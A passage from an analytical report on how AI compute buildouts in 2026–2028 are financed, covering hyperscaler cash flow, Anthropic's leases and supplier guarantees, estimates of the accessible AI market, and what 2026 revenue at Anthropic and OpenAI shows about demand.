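| Whole industry, 100 GW | $1–1.5 trillion | $1.5–2.25 trillion |

Two people familiar with Anthropic's finances told Reuters that the company forecasts revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 (CNA, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). That revenue would cover 15 gigawatts at up to about $13 billion each, with nothing left for staff or other costs. Even at the lowest price, it would be below the planned ratio.

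The comparison overstates the cost for 2028 a little, because Anthropic would reach 15 gigawatts only at the end of the year. If its capacity rose steadily from 9.5 gigawatts, the average for 2028 would be about 12.3, costing $123 billion to $184 billion. Forecast revenue would cover that, though only narrowly at the upper price. Anthropic would face the full annual cost of 15 gigawatts in 2029, so its revenue would have to keep growing. The forecast may also be out of date. It became public in August, and by the end of October Anthropic's run-rate revenue was already about two fifths of the 2028 figure. But if Anthropic also takes the extra 10 gigawatts that Musk described, its revenue would have to exceed the forecast by at least a quarter just to pay for compute.

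Amodei thought the industry might add 100 gigawatts in 2028 alone, on top of the capacity built earlier. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that addition would cost $5 trillion, about five times the world's AI capex in 2026. In the slowest case he found plausible, AI revenue would be only in the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 and would reach the trillions in 2030. Companies would then have to pay $1 trillion or more up to two years before they had the revenue to cover it. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because Google, Meta and others use part of their compute for search, advertising and recommendations, which already pay for themselves. Lenders or investors would still have to provide a very large amount in the meantime.

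### Hyperscaler cash flow

Until 2026, most of that money came from the hyperscalers' existing businesses. Epoch AI found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the five hyperscalers' capex grew about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew about 23 percent. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

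Oracle had already passed that point when Epoch AI published the analysis in June, and Amazon was reaching it. If trends continue, Google's parent Alphabet will follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The crossing date for the companies combined ranges from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on the starting date chosen for the cash flow trend. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in August that the combined crossing had happened in the second quarter.

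Amazon shows how quickly the surplus can disappear. Its operating cash flow rose 30 percent to $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, but its free cash flow, the amount left after capex, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

If both trends continued, the ratio of capex to cash flow would rise each year by a factor of 1.70/1.23, or about 1.4. Two years after capex overtook cash flow, the five companies would be spending 1.9 times the cash they generate. Capex has recently grown faster than 70 percent a year. Epoch AI stresses that these are extrapolations, and that successful AI investments could also make cash flow grow faster.

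A hyperscaler can report record profits while spending more cash than it takes in, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its useful life. It must then cover the shortfall by drawing down its savings, borrowing or selling shares.

### Selling shares

Alphabet announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted at the start of June. The company raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, while Amazon sold bonds.

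The labs have relied on investors from the start. Early in 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round and Anthropic one of $30 billion, each enough to pay for a year of the compute the company then had. In May Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By September 30 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it had committed to spend over the next twelve months.

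Some of this money comes with conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Anthropic's stock market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares while supplying it with more than $20 billion of compute, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

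### Debt and supplier guarantees

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies borrow to buy the chips and construct the buildings, and their lenders rely mainly on Anthropic's promised rent for repayment.

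Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal. The company buys the chips in about 16 stages as they become ready and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the debt, and the lenders can claim the chips if Anthropic defaults. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* points out that the debt doesn't appear on Anthropic's books because the new company carries it.

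Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it must then cover what these lenders are still owed, up to $29 billion. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest. Another $4.5 billion has no guarantee, ranks behind the rest in any default and pays 8.5 percent. The guarantee accounts for only part of this 2.75 percentage point difference, because the higher rate also compensates lenders for the lower ranking.

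The buildings have similar financing. Five data center projects totaling 1.43 gigawatts have raised about $15.2 billion. The cloud company Fluidstack will lease the data centers on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Even with that support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75 percent interest. Epoch AI thinks the rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

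In October Broadcom backed a larger deal. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance another new company to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The equipment could well sell for a low price because fewer companies can use TPUs than Nvidia's chips. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that this makes TPUs harder to lease again.

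Anthropic can also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to pay the rent on its chips, about a third of the cost of a $125.2 billion five-year lease, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic would borrow by issuing notes to Broadcom, normally at 9 percent interest, which it adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 15 percent below the market price. Over five years, $1 billion of this debt would grow to $1.54 billion at the lower rate and $1.84 billion at the higher one. Some kinds of default would also make much of the rent due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

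Nvidia is similarly guaranteeing part of the lease and power payments for a 4.25-gigawatt OpenAI data center in Ohio, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Invests $1.5B In SB Energy For OpenAI Data Center*. Critics, including Burry, accuse Nvidia of circular financing, in which a supplier funds the demand for its own products. Nvidia denies this, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. But if OpenAI can't pay, Nvidia would lose a customer and owe money on the guarantee at the same time.

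### Whether financing will limit compute

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025, when it announced its plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Outside companies have since borrowed nearly all of the $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. The labs are now much larger, so they should be able to support larger deals.

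A lab can still run into a limit. Dylan Patel said suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it had the money. They changed their minds once it had raised the $110 billion. Smaller companies face a harsher market. Yields on CoreWeave's bonds approached 15 percent in October 2026. Borrowing at 15 percent instead of 5.75 percent adds about $2.2 billion a year to the cost of a gigawatt, assuming $35 billion of servers with a five-year life.

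The guarantees will also be hard to extend to much larger deals. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips would cost roughly $600 billion to $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt, its guarantees would exceed $500 billion. Its two guarantees so far could cost it up to $72 billion. With the $42 billion in notes, its exposure to Anthropic could reach about $114 billion, roughly what it expects to earn from all its AI chip sales in fiscal 2027. The amounts won't all peak at once, and Broadcom can bring in a partner to buy the notes, but one supplier probably can't support a buildout of more than 20 gigawatts alone.

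Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, noted that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The labs don't yet earn enough to replace this outside money. Dylan Patel expects them to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, against about $2 trillion of capex across the supply chain. Lenders and suppliers are covering the difference because they expect AI revenue to keep growing, so they are likely to become more cautious if that growth slows.

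## How large the immediately accessible market is

How far AI revenue can grow in the next two years depends on how much customers would pay for AI that already exists or nearly does. Estimates of this market range from about $100 billion a year for each leading company to more than $40 trillion a year in total, mostly because people are measuring different things.

### Market, revenue and value

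The total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a product would earn if everyone who could use it bought it. The immediately accessible market is the part of the TAM that AI companies can win soon, with present or nearly present abilities and ordinary adoption. "Soon" here means within the one to two years between ordering compute and receiving it, since revenue that arrives later can't pay the first bills. The accessible market is the product of four numbers:

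accessible market = value of the work × share AI can do × share of customers who adopt in time × price as a share of the value

Suppose the work is worth $40 trillion a year, AI can do 10 percent of it, a quarter of the possible customers adopt in time, and they pay 30 percent of what the work is worth. The accessible market is then $300 billion a year. The $40 trillion comes from a published estimate, but the other three numbers are invented. Halving any one of them halves the result.

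Current revenue can be lower than the immediately accessible market because labs lack the compute to serve everyone or haven't reached every customer yet. It can also be temporarily higher if companies are trying several AI products and will later keep only one, or if labs sell below cost. The blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026) argues that AI companies had inflated demand with subsidies they could no longer afford. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic earns 3.3 to 5 times what its inference compute costs, which suggests that this was not true of Anthropic by mid-2026.

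Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Most of that value could go to AI's users rather than to AI companies. *AI Will Supercharge Modelbusters* (George and Rodriguez, 2025) reports that companies cut their customer service costs by about 60 percent when they moved to the AI firm Decagon. A company that spent $100 million would now pay about $40 million, and if Decagon rents its model from a lab, the lab gets only part of that.

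Companies selling shares tend to quote their total addressable market (TAM). In its prospectus, Anthropic valued the work of the world's knowledge workers in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for business applications of AI, about 70 percent of US economic output. Uber once counted all travel by private car and public transport worldwide to reach $6 trillion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). The cloud data company Snowflake used a narrower method, multiplying its number of potential customers by what each might spend, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*.

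The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* makes the fair criticism that each company stretched its definition "until the number stopped constraining anything". Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of October was 0.2 percent of $40 trillion, and a figure that large can't help anyone decide whether to order 15 gigawatts or 25.

### The published estimates

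The lowest estimates are based on comparisons with today's technology giants. A company that sells something mildly useful to nearly everyone in the world has revenue of roughly $100 billion a year. In 2025 it seemed plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic could each reach that level through adoption alone, with models close to those already on sale. The comparison is rough, since Meta's annual revenue is more than $200 billion.

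Revenue of $100 billion would comfortably pay for the roughly 5 gigawatts that each lab should have by the end of 2026, but not for the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic plans for 2028. Anthropic is therefore already ordering compute on the assumption of a larger market.

In the February 2026 interview, Patel understood Amodei to mean that the market would be $200 billion by 2028. Amodei would not give exact figures for Anthropic but replied that Patel's numbers were too small. The $200 billion figure was too low for the whole industry. The research outlet Exponential View estimates that the generative AI market is already approaching that size, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*.

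Epoch AI's estimate comes closest to the accessible market as defined here, because it holds model ability fixed. Epoch AI expects that if models stopped improving, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted them. It also expects that if Anthropic and OpenAI together pass $300 billion in annual revenue by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops then. But "eventually" may be too late, since an industry that takes ten years to reach $1 trillion can't use that money to pay for compute in 2028.

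Amodei's slow case instead assumes that AI reaches the level of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2028, and that customers then take two years to put it to use. In that scenario, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and in the trillions by 2030, so the trillions come from a large gain in ability. But he also told Patel that existing training methods are enough to generate trillions in revenue, even if models never learn on the job as people do.

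SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) forecast just under $2 trillion of total AI revenue by 2030, against nearly $4 trillion of capital spending. That revenue would average about $400 billion a year over the five years from 2026. Forecasts for single companies have since risen a lot. The table compares Anthropic's hopes in late 2025, from The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, with a Goldman Sachs forecast a year later, from Realtid's *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos*. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

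| Year | Anthropic's projection, November 2025 | Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | Yearly growth in Goldman's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15.2 | 52 | 11× |
| 2027 | 38.9 | 136 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | up to 70 | no figure | 1.8× |
| 2029 | no figure | 442 | 1.8× |
| 2030 | no figure | about 685 | 1.5× |

Goldman forecasts that Anthropic's revenue will reach $685 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Goldman has a reason to be optimistic because it is helping to sell Anthropic's shares, but it still expects revenue to grow less than threefold in 2027 and less than twofold in each later year. If growth is even across 2028 and 2029, its forecast implies about $245 billion for 2028, somewhat above the $190 billion to $200 billion that CNA reported as Anthropic's own projection in August.

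The largest estimates are based on what employers pay people. George and Rodriguez of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put the market for white-collar services at $6 trillion, 20 times what American companies spend on business software. Patel puts the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year. With markets this large, AI companies could outgrow the software industry, which sold about $400 billion of cloud software in 2024. To earn much more than that, AI companies need customers to pay for AI with money that now goes to staff and outside services.

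Potential AI revenue is smaller than the wage figures because customers switch partly to save money. If every buyer in the $6 trillion market switched and saved as much as Decagon's customers, and AI could do all the work, AI companies would collect $2.4 trillion.

### The exhaustion argument

These estimates matter for compute because of an argument that doesn't need an exact figure for the market:

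1. At any given level of ability, customers will pay only a finite amount for AI.
2. Revenue that multiplies every year reaches any finite amount within a few years.
3. The cost of compute also multiplies every year, and revenue must eventually cover it.
4. So once revenue nears the limit, compute can keep multiplying only if better models enlarge the market as fast as compute costs rise.

If revenue starts at R and grows by a factor g each year, the time it takes to reach a limit M is:

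years = ln(M/R) / ln(g)

Annual revenue that starts at $150 billion and triples each year passes $1 trillion after 1.7 years. The starting figure is slightly more than the combined run-rate revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the fall of 2026. The table gives the same calculation for other limits and growth rates.

| Limit on yearly revenue | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
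| $6 trillion (white-collar services) | 5.3 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| $40 trillion (knowledge work) | 8.1 years | 5.1 years | 2.4 years |
| $118 trillion (the world economy in 2025) | 9.6 years | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |

If revenue triples every year, it reaches a limit ten times higher than estimated only 2.1 years later. That delay still matters here because the period in question is just two years. Revenue could triple in 2027 but not again in 2028 if the limit is $1 trillion, whereas a $6 trillion limit would allow it to triple in both years.

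At the recent pace of chip improvement, spending must double each year for compute to triple, and rise 2.7-fold for compute to quadruple. If labs keep spending the same share of revenue on compute, their revenue must grow at those rates too. Once revenue has caught up with the accessible market, the market must also grow that fast.

Investors can cover the difference for a time. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that more funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. A later slowdown would probably do more damage, because the industry would have more debt by then.

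### Whether better models enlarge the market fast enough

No one seriously disputes that the market is finite, but people disagree about how far away the limit is and how quickly new models move it. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth couldn't go on forever because "the GDP is only so large". He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20 percent a year, far below the growth rate of compute.

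If test results improve by about the same amount each time training compute triples, then each equal step in ability has to double the market. Small gains in ability can open up a lot of work. If a job has 20 steps and every one must go right, an AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of such jobs without an error. At 99 percent, it finishes 82 percent, so the work it can do unsupervised more than doubles. Amodei sees reliability as similarly important when AI uses ordinary computer programs. Scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a year and a quarter, but he thought models still had to pass a certain threshold of reliability before customers could rely on them widely.

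The gains from higher reliability are also limited. Raising reliability from 99 to 99.8 percent lifts the share of finished jobs from 82 to 96 percent. After that, the market grows only if the AI can take on longer or different jobs. Amodei expects robotics to open another market worth trillions, perhaps a year or two after AI transforms office work, but that would be too late to pay for much of the compute on order for 2028.

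Past revenue growth doesn't show how fast improvements in AI's ability enlarge the accessible market, because adoption was rising too. Suppose AI companies have won a third of the accessible market, which doubles each year while their revenue triples. Their share then grows 1.5-fold a year, and they have the whole market after 2.7 years. Until then, their revenue grows as it would if the market were tripling each year and their share were constant.

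### Prices and competition

Cheaper AI can make the market larger or smaller, depending on how strongly usage responds to price. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, e. If the price falls tenfold, usage rises by a factor of 10^e and total spending changes by a factor of 10^(e−1). Spending therefore doubles if e is 1.3 and halves if e is 0.7.

George and Rodriguez expect demand to surge as AI gets cheaper. They cite a Stanford finding that the price of a given level of AI ability fell 99.7 percent in two years. Usage of AI at that level would have had to rise more than 300-fold to bring in the same revenue. AI revenue grew a lot over the same years, but models also improved and new customers arrived, so the growth doesn't show the effect of price cuts alone.

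How much of the market the leading labs can keep depends on competition. The essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that openly available models are only a few months to a year behind the best ones. If the leading labs charged too much, others could rent chips and sell a similar service for less. AI could then transform the economy without earning a profit for the companies that make the models. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Fortune that he expects similar pressure from specialised models that companies build on cheap open ones.

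Amodei's answer is that AI will resemble cloud computing, in which three or four companies earn moderate profits. He referred to the Cournot model, an economic model of markets with few sellers. In its simplest form, n identical companies each keep a margin over running costs of:

margin = 1 / (n × e)

Three labs would keep 26 percent of revenue if e is 1.3 and 48 percent if e is 0.7. So if price cuts increase total spending, labs keep a smaller share of it. Both margins are too low for Amodei's hypothetical lab, which needs more than 50 percent because it spends half of its compute on training. His case therefore depends on the labs' models staying different enough that customers won't just pick the cheapest. He thinks they already differ more than cloud services do, but concedes that this could change if AI becomes able to build AI models by itself.

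This is also a problem for estimates that assume abilities stop improving. If the best models stopped improving, open models would probably catch up within a year or so, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the models. The labs that trained the best models might then earn less even as more people used AI than ever.

### How fast customers adopt

Amodei attributes much of the gap between AI's abilities and its revenue to slow adoption. A developer at a startup can start using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, immediately. At a large company, the legal and security teams have to approve it, a senior manager has to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and someone has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Even after AI matches a country of geniuses, he thinks trillions in revenue could take one or two years to arrive. He can imagine it taking five years, but doubts it would.

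Patel replied that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption when the models aren't good enough. He argued that AI should be easier to bring in than new employees, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company can deploy as many copies as it likes once one has proved itself. Yet companies still hire people. Patel does too, because although models do about a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, he can't coach them over several months as he would an employee.

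If slow adoption is holding revenue back, labs could grow for years without better models and could survive a pause in progress. But if missing abilities are the main obstacle, revenue may already be close to the limit for present models, and the labs need revenue from the next generation to pay for the compute they have ordered.

There is some evidence for each view. George and Rodriguez wrote in 2025 that AI companies had tackled only a handful of the 40 jobs that a Microsoft study found most open to disruption. That suggests a large untapped market, though their firm invests in startups that hope to serve it. In the case of Patel's clips, a willing customer with no legal department to block the purchase still didn't buy.

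Slow adoption keeps labs' revenue growing after progress slows, but it also delays revenue that they may need to pay for compute. Models not much better than today's might earn $10 trillion a year after another decade of building products and reorganising industries, but they could hardly earn that much by 2029.

### Tracking revenue instead

One reply is that nobody can estimate the market in advance, so forecasters shouldn't try. Companies see what last year's investment earned before they decide on this year's, so their decisions will follow revenue. On this view, anyone who wants to predict compute should forecast revenue and check the forecast as results come in.

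Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $70 billion in the fall of 2026. Less than a year earlier, the company had hoped to earn that much in 2028. Nobody could have predicted this growth from an estimate of the total addressable market. The 2025 estimate of $100 billion per company from adoption alone is harder to judge, because models have since improved so much that no one can observe what the older ones would have earned.

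But it is hard to tell from revenue that a market is about to fill up. Sales of new products often follow an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing gradually as fewer potential customers remain. Here is such a curve for a market of fixed size, in which revenue would triple every year if customers never ran out.

| Year | Share of the market won | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.8× |
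| 1 | 25% | 2.5× |
| 2 | 50% | 2× |
| 3 | 75% | 1.5× |
| 4 | 90% | 1.2× |

In year 1, revenue has just grown 2.5-fold and the industry looks healthy. If labs order the next year's compute expecting the same growth, revenue falls 20 percent short of what they expected. If they have to order two years ahead, they expect revenue to reach more than six times its current level, but it only triples, leaving it 52 percent short.

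Slowing revenue growth is also hard to interpret. It can mean that a lab lacks the compute to serve its customers and should order more, or that it has run out of customers and should order less. Prices help to distinguish the two cases. A lab that is turning customers away can raise prices without losing revenue, while one that is running out of customers usually has to cut prices.

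## What AI company revenue in 2026 shows about that market

Anthropic and OpenAI both had slow months in 2026, but mostly at different times. OpenAI missed its targets early in the year while Anthropic's sales grew rapidly. Anthropic slowed in late summer as OpenAI recovered, and in the fall OpenAI stopped growing while Anthropic's growth sped up again.

### The year's figures

Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew ninefold in ten months. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from InterCapital (2026), Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) and Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

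| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | |
| Early April 2026 | 30 | about 7 |
| Late May | 47 | about 9 |
| End of July | 65 | about 9 |
| End of September | 71 | 3 |
| End of October | 81 | 10 |

On the S-curve in the previous section, the amount added each year is largest when the market is about half full. Anthropic's monthly additions to run-rate revenue fell by two thirds in August and September, as they would if the market had passed that point, but returned to the spring level in October. October's figure may overstate growth, because one busy month can raise the run rate a lot. Anthropic warned investors that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

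Booked revenue changes more slowly. Amounts are again in billions of dollars. The OpenAI revenue figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the growth rates in ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Growth | Operating result | OpenAI revenue | Growth | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 132% | −1.7 | about 5.7 | no figure | no figure |
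| Second | 11.6 | 144% | 1.0 | about 6.7 | 18% | −10.1 |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 | 10 | about 50% | −10.9 |

Anthropic's $567 million loss in the third quarter is a poor measure of demand. Besides the expensive short-term compute, the quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Adjusted operating income, which is closer to OpenAI's measure, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion but fell from 19 to 15 percent of revenue, so growth had become more expensive.

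Mint reported in April that OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and its ChatGPT revenue target for that year, after Google's Gemini took some of its market. It then missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 as Anthropic won coding and business customers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told colleagues she worried the company might not be able to pay for future compute if revenue didn't grow fast enough.

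The September release of GPT-6 brought OpenAI a surge in sales, and the company's annualized revenue reached close to $50 billion at the end of that month. It was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times (2026). People familiar with the matter blamed a cool reception for the next model, GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so it can explain at most the last two weeks of the stall.

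Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that in early October OpenAI told investors to expect annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which required 40 percent growth in three months. OpenAI has also told them that revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a finance blog's sceptical account of the stall. If annualized revenue starts 2027 at $50 billion and grows steadily, it must rise almost fourfold, to about $190 billion, for the year's total to reach $105 billion.

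Quarterly accounts might not show the stall at first. If OpenAI's annualized revenue stays at $50 billion through December, its fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter, even though sales will not have grown during those three months.

Google's AI revenue can't be separated from the rest of its business. Ehsan reports that Google Cloud grew 103 percent, but it also rents compute to Anthropic, so adding its revenue to Anthropic's would count some money twice. Google announced in the spring that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Corporate America Is Starting to Ration AI as Cost Skyrockets*. A token is a piece of text about the size of a word fragment, and labs charge most business customers by the token. The total doesn't show how many of these tokens anyone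 paid for.

### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI treat sales through cloud partners differently in their run rates. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as an expense, which is called gross accounting. OpenAI leaves cloud partners' sales out of its annualized revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*.

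In 2025, partners kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic sales they made, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that rate, October's $81 billion would be about $75 billion net of partner fees. But these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase equal to a sixth of Anthropic's total revenue for the period. Deducting a sixth from the October figure gives about $68 billion.

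Including partners' gross revenue in OpenAI's figure instead narrows the gap between the companies even more. OpenAI's September figure then becomes $68 billion, close to Anthropic's $71 billion, according to a CNBC report in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). The accounting method matters a lot when comparing the labs' size, but much less when measuring their growth, as long as each company sticks to its own method.

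### What each explanation predicts

Besides a full market or a shortage of compute, slower growth could be due to falling prices or customers switching between labs. If customers are only switching, one lab has ordered too much compute and another too little. Falling prices could leave labs with too much compute or too little, depending on how much more customers buy.

| Explanation | Total industry revenue | Prices | Rationing by labs | Spending per customer |
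|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market is filling | slows at every lab | fall | none | levels off |
| Customers are moving to rivals | keeps growing | may fall | none at the lab that loses customers | falls at one lab and rises at another |
| Labs have too little compute to sell | grows as capacity arrives | hold or rise | widespread | stays below what customers want |
| Prices are falling | grows more slowly than usage | fall | none | flat, with more usage |

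### Customers moving between labs

The two labs' combined revenue is the best test of whether customers are switching between them. It rose by about $7.9 billion from the first quarter to the second and by about $8.7 billion from the second to the third, when Anthropic slowed. The combined growth rate fell from about 75 percent to 48 percent, but 48 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year.

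Other evidence suggests that customers switch providers. Freedom Bunker reports on a *Wall Street Journal* chart of data from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers use many companies' models. In the chart, OpenAI's share of business spending on the two labs rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 appeared, then fell to the mid-30s. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said in Phillips' *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) that a new model can shift billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another. Contracts do little to stop this. Kharazian writes in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that customers have told him they have the stronger negotiating position and that their contracts are not very restrictive.

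Zvi Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic's weak third quarter on disappointing models and stronger rivals, and expected a recovery after the release of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's run rate then rose by $10 billion in October. This is some evidence that customers were switching between AI providers, because Mowshowitz made the prediction before Anthropic published the figure.

AI labs also lose revenue when customers move to their own tools, even if demand for AI hasn't changed. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models and have since pushed staff towards in-house alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

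But customers switching between labs can't explain everything. Ramp sees what tens of thousands of American businesses pay for AI, and their total spending on tokens hardly grew in August or September. In October, spending on OpenAI rose 2.1 percent and spending on Anthropic rose 0.5 percent, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). If customers had only moved from one lab to the other, one of these figures should have been much higher.

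Ramp's figure for Anthropic is also far below the 14 percent rise in the company's own run rate that month. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and its data may miss much of what businesses buy through their cloud accounts, where Anthropic makes almost half its sales. Ramp's data is therefore more useful for tracking prices and customer behavior than for estimating the industry's total revenue.

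### Falling prices

Prices rose in the spring and have fallen since. Ramp's index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic peaked at $1.22 per million tokens in late February and had fallen 48 percent by late October. A second index, from Silicon Data, fell 54 percent from its May peak. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, according to Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026).

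These indexes fall both when labs cut prices and when customers choose cheaper models (Los Angeles Times, *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile*, 2026). Between early August and September, the most advanced models' share of usage on Ramp fell from 53 to 45 percent. AI agents also lower the indexes because they reread a lot of stored text, which labs charge less for.

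Customers have responded to lower prices by using more AI for about the same money. In October the average price in Ramp's data fell 21 percent and AI spending rose 1.65 percent, so usage must have grown by nearly 30 percent. That is an elasticity of about 1.07, barely above 1, the level at which price cuts leave revenue unchanged. The figure is rough because better models and new customers also raised usage, but it is far too low for price cuts to multiply revenue.

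Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said that cheaper AI had led businesses to spend more in total for two years, but that this stopped in the fall. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), he suggests that once a model is good enough for a task such as accounting, a smarter one adds little, and the customer would rather have the same work done for less. If he is right, better models no longer enlarge the market for routine work, and the labs depend on finding harder work for their models to do. Glyman added that new models might change this and that "it may not be permanent".

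Freedom Bunker estimates from a Ramp chart that business spending on OpenAI's tokens halved in the ten weeks after mid-September, with both prices and usage falling. That is hard to reconcile with the 2.1 percent increase Ramp itself reported for October, or with OpenAI's flat total. For all three to be true, nearly all of the drop would have to have come in November, and other sales would have to have made up for it.

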